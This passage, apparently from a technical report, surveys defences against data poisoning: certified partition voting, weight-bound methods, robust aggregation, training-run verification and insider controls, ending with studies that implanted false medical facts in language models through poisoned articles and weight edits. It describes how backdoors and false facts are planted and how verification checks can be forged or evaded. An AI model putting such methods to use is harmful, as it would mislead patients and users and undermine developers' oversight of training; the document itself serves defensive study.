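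*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the bound also applies to backdoors. The models vote on the input with the trigger in it, so 11 planted records can't change the answer to that input either. The trigger might still fool models trained without any poisoned records, but that would be an evasion attack.

### The price in accuracy and computing time

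Each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows how this affected accuracy in Levine and Feizi's tests. The third column gives the median bound, meaning that at least half of the test images got the right answer with a bound at least that high.

| Dataset | Groups | Median bound (insertions or deletions) | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
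| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 photographs) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that 3,000 models trained on about 20 images each can still reach the right answer by majority vote. Photographs are harder. On CIFAR-10 the median bound was nine images, or 0.018% of the dataset, and the vote was right only 70% of the time. (The undefended networks in the SAGE tests reached about 95%, though they may not have been the same kind of network.) Using more groups raises the highest possible bound, which is half the number of groups, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the actual bound, because models trained on only 200 photographs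 each were wrong so often that their votes were split among different answers.

For larger attacks on CIFAR-10, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that partition voting certified a right answer for just over 46% of test images against 10 planted images, and for about 34% against 20.

Each model trains quickly because it sees so little data. On one graphics card, 3,000 digit models need about 13.5 hours at Levine and Feizi's rate of 0.27 minutes each, and the 50 CIFAR-10 models need 75 minutes. The lasting drawback is that every question has to go through every model.

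Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest annotator would. The images can then be trusted, so the models can share features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided into groups. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the vote was right 89.0% of the time and the median bound was 392 flipped labels. A firm that can verify its inputs but not its annotators can therefore get a far stronger guarantee than one that can verify neither.

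### Higher bounds from the same data

Wang and colleagues let the groups overlap. They split the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models, training enough extra models that each record still reaches the same share of them. This helps because some of the models that a record reaches may already favour the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by changing their votes. The method needs several times as many models and only modestly raised the share of test images with a certified right answer, by up to 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

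*Run-Off Election* (2023) instead adds a second round of voting, in which all the models choose between the two leading answers. Models that first voted for another answer can then help decide the result. The method works with either way of grouping the data and needs no additional models.

The ordinary bound is also loose because it assumes that one bad record can change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flipped labels it would take to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 1, with one vote for a third answer. The attacker has to switch four votes, so the ordinary bound is 3. If every model needs at least 20 flipped labels before it switches, the attacker has to flip at least 80, and the bound rises to 79.

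With this calculation, ten groups on CIFAR-10 had a median bound of 219 flipped labels, while 1,000 groups of the same kind of model had 173. This is evidence that strong guarantees don't require a great many models, although Levine and Feizi had already reported a higher median of 392 with 1,000 groups and a different model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a slightly easier median, taken only over the images that the vote gets right. Their method covers only changes to labels, and their main results are exact only for infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation that real networks approach as their layers get wider.

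Some large models need only a few examples to learn each new class. For these models, *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adds information from text to the example images. With seven poisoned examples, one version of the method certified 48% of answers on a standard image dataset, while partition voting certified none.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a model needs at least n clean records to get an answer right, no defence can protect a dataset of N records against more than about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that it uses the learning method that needs the fewest records. The table above is consistent with the conjecture, since a model can learn something about digits from 20 images, but 200 photographs are too few for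 CIFAR-10.

### Bounding every weight that training could reach

The other approach keeps a single model and its ordinary training procedure. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates the lowest and highest possible value of every weight, given a limit on how many records an attacker may change. If an answer is the same for all weights in those ranges, no attack within that limit can alter it.

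One training step shows how this works. A weight stands at 2.0, the step size is 0.1, and the four records in the batch have gradients of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Their average is 0.3, so the new weight is 2.0 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.97. Now let the attacker replace one record with anything at all. The developer clips every gradient to between −1 and 1, which limits the damage from even an absurd record:

- Replacing a 0.4 with −1 gives the lowest possible average, −0.05, and a weight of 2.005.
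- Replacing a 0.2 with 1 gives the highest possible average, 0.5, and a weight of 1.95.

After this step, the weight lies between 1.95 and 2.005. The next step calculates gradients over that whole range, so the range usually widens. After training, the developer works out the lowest and highest score each answer could get. The model's answer is safe if its lowest score is above the highest score of every other answer.

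The ranges quickly become much wider than they need to be, because the calculation picks the most damaging record separately for each weight, and the same record is unlikely to be the most damaging for every weight. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that guarantees are weaker when there are more than two classes.

The bounds can still be informative for fine-tuning, where only part of a network changes. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000 that each included 3,000 scans of a condition new to the network. An attacker would have had to mislabel at least 600 of those 3,000 before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining.

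On handwritten digits with flipped labels, partition voting gave stronger guarantees in every setting that Sosnin and colleagues compared. They say it takes about 20 hours for 3,000 models, compared with a few seconds for their own method. Levine and Feizi's figures imply a shorter time, about eight hours when only labels are at risk, plus the time to learn the shared features. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), an earlier paper on bounding the weights, also acknowledges that partition methods work with larger models.

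More computation can narrow the ranges. Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with ten weights on 128 records and allowed one flipped label. The simple method took about two seconds, and the widths of the ten ranges added up to 340. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and reduced the total to 15.

### Exact answers for very small models

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) takes the exact calculation further and finds the worst attack itself. A mixed-integer program is a set of equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each record has an unknown that is 1 if the attacker alters that record and 0 otherwise. Further equations describe every training step and the final test, all within one large problem.

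A solver then searches for the change that does the most harm. Any solution it finds is a working attack, so at least that much damage is possible. By ruling out groups of possible changes, the solver also lowers the upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When that limit equals the damage from the worst attack found, the developer knows the worst case exactly.

The method was tested only on small models and datasets. Every model was a single linear layer, and the training sets held 80 flowers, 100 artificial points and 320 diabetes patients. On the artificial points, with an hour of computing, the solver proved the worst case only for five or fewer flipped labels. For six or more, the limit was still valid but may have been too pessimistic. The result also holds for only one random seed and one order of the records, so a developer who retrains with another seed has to repeat the computation.

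The looser methods guaranteed nothing on these small datasets, where their certified accuracy was 0%. Exact certification could therefore show how much of a poor guarantee from these methods reflects a real weakness and how much comes from their approximations, but it is no use for protecting even a modest neural network.

### When several firms train one model

A guarantee that holds only for a limited number of bad records gives little protection against a dishonest firm in a shared pool, like the one proposed for the printing houses, because the firm can upload thousands of false records. Assigning records to groups by hash would spread the false ones over all the groups, where they could affect every vote.

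The pool could instead make each firm a group of its own. A dishonest firm then controls only one vote, however many records it uploads. If five firms' models vote 4 to 1, the lead is 3 and the bound is floor(3/2) = 1 dishonest firm. But each model then learns only from its own firm's faults, which defeats much of the purpose of pooling.

Alternatively, the firms can train one shared model without exchanging records. Each firm uses its own data to compute an update to the weights and sends it to a coordinator, which combines the updates. If the coordinator averages them, one extreme update can shift the result by any amount. The median resists this, as does a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

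Suppose five firms' honest updates for one weight are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The firm with 1.3 turns dishonest and sends −8 instead, then the firm with 0.9 does the same, and then the firm with 1.0.

| Dishonest firms | Average | Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| 1 of 5 | −0.76 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 of 5 | −2.54 | −1.97 | 1.0 |
| 3 of 5 | −4.34 | −4.97 | −8.0 |

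The trimmed mean fails once dishonest firms outnumber the values dropped at each end. The median works until dishonest firms are a majority, after which the attacker can choose the result. Both methods count each member of the pool as a separate firm, so the coordinator has to check that one attacker hasn't joined under several company names.

The median is also easier to manipulate when honest firms' values differ widely. If two honest firms send 0 and two send 2, a dishonest fifth firm can set the median to any value from 0 to 2 by sending that value, and nothing it sends will look odd.

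The median can also discard good information. Four firms that have never seen a certain fault might send 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, while the only firm that has seen it sends the correct value, 3.0. The average would be 0.68, but the median is 0.1, so the shared model hardly learns from that firm.

The median also doesn't provide a certified bound on answers. As long as the dishonest firms are in the minority, it keeps each weight's change within the range of the honest updates, but small shifts within that range can add up over many rounds of training. A pool of similar firms with similar machines could reasonably use the median, but a pool that exists because its members see different faults would do better to keep the average and examine outlying updates by hand.

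### What a bound of this size means for a language model

Each token in a language model's answer influences the next, so *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition voting one token at a time. The models vote on a token, the winning token is added to the text, and they vote again. Changing any token changes the passage, so the passage's bound is the lowest bound of any token in it.

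Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish a guarantee that the text will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not make a particular harmful statement. The second matters more for an implanted fact and is easier to give. Suppose 50 models vote on a drug's dose, with 35 for "5 mg", 12 for "unknown" and 3 for "50 mg". Twelve switched votes could change the answer to "unknown", but "50 mg" needs 16 switched votes even to tie, so up to 15 planted records cannot produce the dangerous answer.

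In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-weight model on each group. The median bound against a switch to another valid tool call was 249 changed examples, close to the maximum of 250. The models' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, but running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

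Guarantees for free-running text are much shorter. With human preference data split into 20 groups and models of 1 to 4 billion weights, plain voting certified about the first six tokens of a response against one changed example, but less than one token on average against nine. Against nine changes, a run-off vote raised the share of responses with a certified first token from 46% to 62% for one model and from 10% to 42% for another.

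Voting can also help when an attacker poisons far more data than any of these bounds cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack on one model succeeded 49% of the time without voting and 6% with it.

In pre-training, guaranteeing an answer against 250 planted documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor, would require the leading answer to have about 500 more votes than the runner-up. That takes at least 500 models in near-complete agreement. If a developer divided ten trillion tokens among 500 models, each would get 20 billion, enough for a model of about 1 billion weights by the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight. The same data could train a single model of 500 billion weights.

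The main obstacle is that the developer would end up with 500 weak models whose answers are combined. Rare facts would suffer most, because a fact that only 100 documents state can reach at most 100 of the models, and the other 400 models' answers would be guesses. Computing power is less of an obstacle. The computation needed for training grows roughly with weights times tokens, so all 500 small runs together would take about a 500th of the computation of the large one.

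In practice, an attacker might need far more than 250 documents to change the result of such a vote, since a hash would leave most of the models with one poisoned document or none. If each model needed about 250 to learn the backdoor, planting it in a majority of them would take more than 60,000. Nobody has proved this for language models, though, so the certified bound must be calculated as if one poisoned document could change a model's vote.

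None of these methods certifies what a large language model learns in pre-training. Ghitu and Wicker's largest model had 4 billion weights, and their guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The models in each vote all started from the same pre-trained weights, so a false fact in those weights could win every vote and receive the highest possible bound.

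## Tampering with the training run, and proving what was run

A certified bound covers only altered records, so it holds only if the training program ran as the developer wrote it. Someone who can change the program, a library it loads, the order of the records or a saved checkpoint can change the weights without altering any record, and every hash of the dataset will still match.

The order of the training records can by itself change the final weights. Suppose a weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.5, and two records pull the weight towards 1 and 3 (each gradient is the weight minus the record's value). If training uses the 1 first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If it uses the 3 first, the weight moves to 1.5 and then to 1.25. With small steps and a random order, these differences mostly cancel out over a long run, but an attacker who chooses the order can make them add up.

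### What depends on random numbers

Training programs usually order the records using a pseudorandom number generator, which turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone who learns the seed can work out the whole sequence, and anyone able to set it can choose among sequences.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) traces what else in training depends on these numbers and what an attacker could gain by controlling them.

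| Use of random numbers | What tampering could do |
|---|---|
| Splitting records into training and test sets | Leave out chosen records or classes |
| Ordering records and batches | Lower accuracy, slow training or plant a backdoor |
| Randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring training images | Plant a backdoor while overall accuracy stays the same |
| Setting the starting weights | Lower accuracy or lengthen training |
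| Dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) | Make the model worse on chosen classes |

An attacker can exploit a weak random number generator already in use or plant a bad one in a library. Prabhu and colleagues found weak defaults in several common libraries. Keras starts from the same fixed text unless the user changes it, and some privacy tools take the seed from the system clock. If the clock counts microseconds and an attacker knows the starting time to within ten seconds, there are only ten million possible seeds, and a computer can try them all.

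Their own tool, RNGGuard, works with the PyTorch library. It first searches the source code for every function that depends on random numbers. During training, it can either replace insecure functions with safer ones or test the numbers in samples of 100 and warn the developer if they don't follow the expected distribution. When Prabhu and colleagues altered the function that sets the starting weights, RNGGuard could detect the change in either mode.

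One pass through CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds with the safer functions and 132 seconds with the tests. In a slower kind of training that adds random noise to protect privacy, a pass took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with the tests. Testing only every tenth sequence, while training continued in parallel, cut this to 108 seconds.

The tool warns when a sample would be less than 1% likely if the numbers were random, so even numbers that nobody has tampered with will set off about one warning in every 100 tests. If somebody tries thousands of seeds and keeps the one whose sequence suits them, the numbers should still pass, because they come from a sound generator. A developer could prevent this by recording the seed and taking it from a source that nobody on the team controls, such as a public lottery draw on a date fixed in advance.

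Prabhu and colleagues point to in-toto and Sigstore for dealing with tampered libraries. These existing tools protect software on its way from its makers to its users. They stop an outsider from swapping the library, but they can't help if the makers' own version is insecure.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern belonged to a team that develops advertising technology. The company called the affected work a research project, according to Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project*.

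Much of what else circulated is rumour or in dispute. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that the company denied that the interference affected its commercial operations or its large language models, that the damage exceeded $10 million, and that a system of thousands of graphics processors was involved. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* gives the rumoured number of processors as 8,000, which the company also called inaccurate. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) report, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, presents the $10 million as fact. The South China Morning Post reported that an anonymous web page carried a recording of the intern allegedly admitting to uploading "malicious code", but an anonymous recording is weak evidence of how anyone interfered.

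The confirmed part shows that the insider threat is real. An intern on an advertising team, who had no experience with the company's AI Lab, apparently interfered with a model's training. Interference that disrupts a project tends to be noticed. If an insider instead changed a few steps of a run that otherwise finished normally, the developer would need some record of the run to detect the change.

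### Recording a run so that others can repeat parts of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed such a record:

1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, for example every 100 steps. The trainer also records which data went into each batch, hashes of those data, and settings such as the step size.
2. The trainer signs the record and can have it timestamped.
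3. A verifier checks that the starting weights look like random draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
4. The verifier loads one of the saved checkpoints, repeats the steps that follow it with the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. The interval passes if the two sets of weights are closer than a chosen tolerance.

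The main burden is storage. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints need 14 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne consider keeping even more, including the gradients and random seeds at every step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

Jia and colleagues designed the record to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done on hired computers. They argued that forging a record for a stolen model would take at least as much computation as honest training. To save effort, they had the verifier re-run only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, expecting forgeries to contain unusually large ones.

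The claim about how much computation forgery requires did not hold up. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, presented forgeries that passed the check using a fraction of the computation earlier ones needed. Another team had already forged records, but only when the verifier used loose settings. Fang and colleagues found deeper weaknesses. A forger who knows that the verifier examines the largest changes can influence which intervals it picks, and can also keep the forgery's errors within the tolerance.

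Fang and colleagues therefore claimed only that nobody can prove a check of this kind secure without a better theory of how training behaves. A record that passes the check is still evidence that the run was honest, particularly if the trainer had no reason to forge it, but it doesn't rule out skilled forgery.

### Why identical runs end with different weights

The verifier needs a tolerance because two runs with the same data, code and seed can still end with slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a processor that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total is 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

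A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units and may combine their results in a different order each time. The resulting rounding differences start out tiny, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last. The verifier therefore re-runs short intervals, starting each from a saved checkpoint.

The verifier will reject honest runs if the tolerance is too small, and will accept a tampered interval if the tolerance is too large. Fang and colleagues say there is no good way to find the best value, because nobody has a precise model of how the rounding noise affects training.

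Removing the noise would be better, because if a run were exactly repeatable, the verifier could compare hashes of the weights without needing a tolerance. Banerjee and Aarne call repeatable training a promising direction that needs more research. They also note that a finished model has one fixed hash to check against, while the weights of a model in training change at every step.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses these hardware differences so that an auditor can re-run the training. For VGG-11, an image network, training and auditing took about six seconds per step. The owner has to trust the auditor, who needs the training data to repeat the run.

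### How many intervals to re-run

Suppose a record divides a run into 1,000 intervals, an insider has altered ten of them, and the verifier re-runs 100 chosen at random. The first altered interval escapes with a probability of 900/1,000, because the verifier skips 900 of the 1,000. If it escapes, the second does so with a probability of 899/999, and so on:

chance of missing all ten = 900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 ≈ 0.35

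If the insider altered only one interval, the chance of missing it is 90%.

| Intervals re-run, out of 1,000 | Chance of missing one altered interval | Chance of missing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 300 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that an altered interval always fails when the verifier re-runs it, which depends on the tolerance.

Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who skipped or faked much of the run, but badly against someone who needs to change very little. Souly and colleagues needed only four fully poisoned batches to plant their German backdoor, which would fit easily into one interval. The verifier would have to re-run 950 of the 1,000 intervals for a 95% chance of finding it.

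The verifier can run some checks on every interval because they take less computation than re-running it. These checks can confirm that each interval starts with the weights the previous one ended with, that the last one ends with the submitted model, and that the listed data all belong to the signed dataset. Only re-running can test whether the trainer used the listed data.

### SciCheck

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines re-running the training with a statistical check, so that scientists can verify each other's models. Before training, the trainer posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, network design and training procedure. During training, the trainer records statistics on the gradients and weights for every batch and, after each pass through the data, puts the root of a Merkle tree of that pass's checkpoints in a tamper-evident ledger. The verifier trains a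 separate reference model from the same blueprint and then makes two checks.

The first compares the trainer's statistics with those of the reference run. The most useful one measures how consistently the gradients point in one direction:

effective signal = (average gradient)² / (average of the squared gradients)

If four weights all have a gradient of 0.3, the effective signal is 0.09 / 0.09 = 1. If someone tampers with the code to flip the sign of one gradient, the average falls to 0.15 and the effective signal to 0.0225 / 0.09 = 0.25. Flipping a share s of the signs multiplies the signal by about (1 − 2s)², so flipping 10% leaves 64% of the signal and flipping 30% leaves 16%. The check rejects a run whose signal is below 40% of the verifier's, so it reliably catches the 30% flip but mostly misses the 10% flip.

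The second check re-runs ten randomly chosen 50-step intervals. For each one, it divides the distance between the verifier's final weights and the recorded ones by the distance the weights moved during the interval. The tolerance is ten times the largest error the verifier finds when repeating intervals of the reference run.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks, which classified particle-physics data, told cats from dogs, and compressed handwritten digits. SciCheck rejected every run with flipped gradient signs and every run with poisoned data. It also rejected 4.4% of honest cat-and-dog runs, but no honest runs of the other two networks. The results for faked runs, in which the trainer skipped part of the training and invented the record, depended on how much was fake:

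| Share of the run that was fake | Fake runs that SciCheck accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31–47% |
| 30% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0% |

Re-running intervals of the training run accounted for almost all of the detection. The faked statistics were copies of real ones with a little noise added, and none of the statistical detectors did much better than chance at identifying the fake runs. If 10% of a run is faked, re-running ten intervals would miss the fraud about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and catching 95% of such runs would require re-running 29 intervals.

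The poisoning result is weaker than it looks because even the smallest attack altered 10% of the training records. Every interval therefore contained many altered records and failed the check. Swapping a few records would affect far fewer intervals, and might change those so little that they stayed within the tolerance. The tolerance for the cat-and-dog network ranged from 5% to 84%, depending on the verifier's reference run. At 84%, the recorded weights could pass even if they were wrong by most of the distance they had moved. One interval passed the verifier's re-run even though the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

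Like a hash, re-running also can't detect poison that was already in the blueprint's dataset.

Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mostly because of the reference run. Re-running the ten intervals takes less than 1.5 seconds, and committing checkpoints one pass at a time cuts storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth. For networks this small, though, a verifier could simply re-run and check every interval. This would take about 25 seconds for one of the mid-sized networks, which is as long as it takes to train. A verifier could also do this for a small fault-diagnosis network like the printing house's.

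The method hasn't been shown to work for large models, since the largest network tested had about 500,000 weights. If a trainer tampered with only one interval, the verifier's chance of drawing it was between 1.5% and 12%. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test forgeries designed to pass re-running. They also warn that the draws must stay secret until the trainer has committed the whole run. If the verifier reveals them after each pass, a trainer who has seen the last of the ten draws knows that nobody will check the rest of the run.

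### Proofs that cover every step

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data or the weights. In a proof of training, the trainer commits to a dataset and proves that the stated procedure turned it into the final weights. The verifier checks a short proof instead of repeating the run. If the proof covers every step, an altered interval can't go undetected by chance.

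Proofs of this kind take a lot of computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and it often involves randomness. Most early research handled only simple models such as decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). That review also describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that reduce the work by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run, so they have the same weakness as re-running a sample.

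Newer systems reduce this overhead. *zkDL* (2023) compresses the proofs across layers, batches and steps, and runs on graphics processors. In Kaizen, each step's proof also confirms that the previous proof was valid, so the trainer doesn't need to keep a separate proof for every step, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning that changes a small part of a language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids proving the training steps.

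| System | Model | Time to produce the proof | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per step | Training |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step | Training |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small updates to a language model | 17–31 seconds per step | Fine-tuning |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds per evaluation | The finished model's score |

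Proving a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years at Kaizen's rate and at most 28 hours at zkDL's. The two were tested on different networks with different batch sizes, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much faster one method is. Both networks are more than a thousand times smaller than the 13-billion-weight model in the last row.

Checking a proof is much quicker than making one. In the fine-tuning system, a laptop verified the proof for a whole run in about 0.18 seconds, but at 17 seconds per step, the trainer would need about two days to prove a run of 10,000 steps.

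In the 13-billion-weight result, the trainer first commits to the weights, then an auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. This order prevents the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test. However, the proof doesn't show what data or code produced the weights, and a normal score doesn't rule out a backdoor. The 131 seconds cover only the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

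For now, having a trusted auditor repeat the run takes far less time than generating a proof of training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that its method is 220 times faster than Kaizen, though dividing the 15 minutes that Liang and colleagues cite by six seconds gives 150. A proof of training is worth the extra time mainly when the owner can't show the data to any auditor and the model is small.

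### Controlling who can change a run

Developers of large models can't yet prove every step of training, and repeating the whole run would double the cost. They depend more on limiting who can change the training process. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strictly limiting who can modify the training data, and requiring approval from more than one person before anyone changes a dataset or data filter or deploys a model.

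The same rule would make sense for starting a run. Two people could sign a file that lists the hashes of the code, the libraries and the dataset, along with the seed and settings, and the training system could be set to start only with both signatures. An employee acting alone could not then substitute a different version of the code. The rule fails if the two people collude, or if the second one signs the file without reading it.

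A log should record every approval and change in a way that reveals later edits. One method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one. For example, suppose three entries are coded as 12, 30 and 8, and the log uses the toy hash from the Merkle tree (7 × previous hash + 3 × new entry, last two digits). Starting from 0, the hashes are 36, 42 and 18. If somebody later changes the 30 to 31, the last two become 45 and 39. An auditor who has kept the original final hash, 18, where the people whose actions are logged can't reach it will see that it doesn't match the new one, 39. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest drives that can be written only once.

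Saved checkpoints help to catch crude tampering with the weights. If somebody adds random noise to the weights, the loss rises sharply compared with earlier checkpoints. A checkpoint swapped in from a poisoned model may not raise the loss at all, so the system should also verify each checkpoint's signature before training resumes.

The filters that clean the data need protection too, because an insider who weakens one can let poison through without editing the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally planting known bad records to check whether the filters still catch them. They also suggest splitting work on the filters among several teams so that few people know how the whole system works. This makes it harder for one insider to write poisoned records that pass the filters, but it slows the work, may make the filters worse, and gives more power to the few who do know the whole system.

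All these controls slow development, which Banerjee and Aarne think discourages companies from adopting them. They may also do little to stop senior executives, who can often override security rules and present unusual access as a business need.

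## False medical facts planted through text and through weights

An attacker can try to make a language model give false medical advice without access to the training run, either by publishing false articles for a developer to collect or by editing the finished model's weights. Two medical teams have each tested one of these routes in the laboratory, aiming to implant false facts rather than backdoors. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, mixed false articles into a public training corpus. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed 1.1% of the weights without altering the training data. (They are a different group from the one behind SAGE.)

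### Two thousand articles among 100 billion tokens

Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a popular text dataset for training language models. Most of its medical material comes from PubMed, a collection of research papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. But according to their paper's supplement, a significant part comes from a general web crawl, which anyone can add to by publishing a page.

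According to TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. GPT-3.5 wrote false articles on ten topics in each field, producing 5,000 articles per topic with an average length of 600 tokens. The other 30 topics served as controls.

The team trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model's data was clean. For each of the other six, false articles from one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Even 0.5% is a large dose, about 157 million tokens. Each field's false articles contained only about 30 million tokens, so each article appeared about five times during training.

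For models with 4 billion weights, trained on 104.7 billion tokens, the team used smaller shares of misinformation, down to 0.001% of the tokens. In *Poison the AI Well*, Tangermann quotes the team as saying that the smallest share was a million tokens of vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate.

To measure the harm, the researchers gave each model the start of a sentence about a medical topic, often naming the topic by a synonym, and let the model continue. They read hundreds of the generated passages themselves and judged whether each could harm a patient.

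The heavily poisoned models wrote more harmful passages about the attacked topics. TechSpot reports that they also did so about medical topics the false articles didn't cover. The smallest poisoned share with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, which raised harmful content by 4.8%. At that level, according to TechSpot, over 7% of answers were wrong. The rise was presumably 4.8 percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8%, such as from 6.9% to 7.2%, would be far too small to detect in a few hundred passages.

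The team trained its own models, all small by current standards, although NYU Langone, the team's hospital, names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the targets. The team put the articles directly into the training batches, where no developer's filter could remove them. It estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to poison a model the size of Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay at 0.001%, which the 250-document experiment gives some reason to doubt.

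### Editing one layer

Han and colleagues rely on earlier research suggesting that language models store many facts in two-layer modules. The first layer turns the subject of a sentence, such as insulin, into a list of numbers called a key. The second multiplies the key by its weights to produce another list, called the value, which makes certain next words more likely. For insulin, one of those words should be "hyperglycemia", or high blood sugar.

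An editor locates the fact by running the subject's name through the model and reading the key that reaches the chosen layer. The editor then searches for a value that makes the false ending likely and adjusts the second layer's weights so that the key produces that value.

A toy layer shows why such an edit affects some answers and not others. Each key has two numbers, and each value has three scores, one each for "high blood sugar", "low blood sugar" and "fever". The edit swaps two weights, a 5 and a 1.

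| Subject | Key | Scores before the edit | Scores after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | (1, 0) | 5, 1, 0 | 1, 5, 0 |
| Insulin, in other words | (0.9, 0.1) | 4.5, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 4.5, 0.4 |
| A drug with a partly similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0, 0.6, 3.2 | 0.6, 3.0, 3.2 |
| Aspirin | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |

The layer now links insulin with low blood sugar, which is a dangerous mistake. Rewording the question doesn't correct this because the new key is close to the old one. Aspirin is unaffected. The third drug's top answer is still "fever", but its second-best answer has changed.

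In a real model the edit is much larger. GPT-J has 6 billion weights, so 1.1% is about 66 million, all in one layer.

### How far the error spread

Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false statements on four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights, one of them specialised in medicine. GPT-4o helped to write the test prompts. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement. After the edits, the correct ending became less probable on average and the false one became sharply more probable, both in the original wording and in paraphrases.

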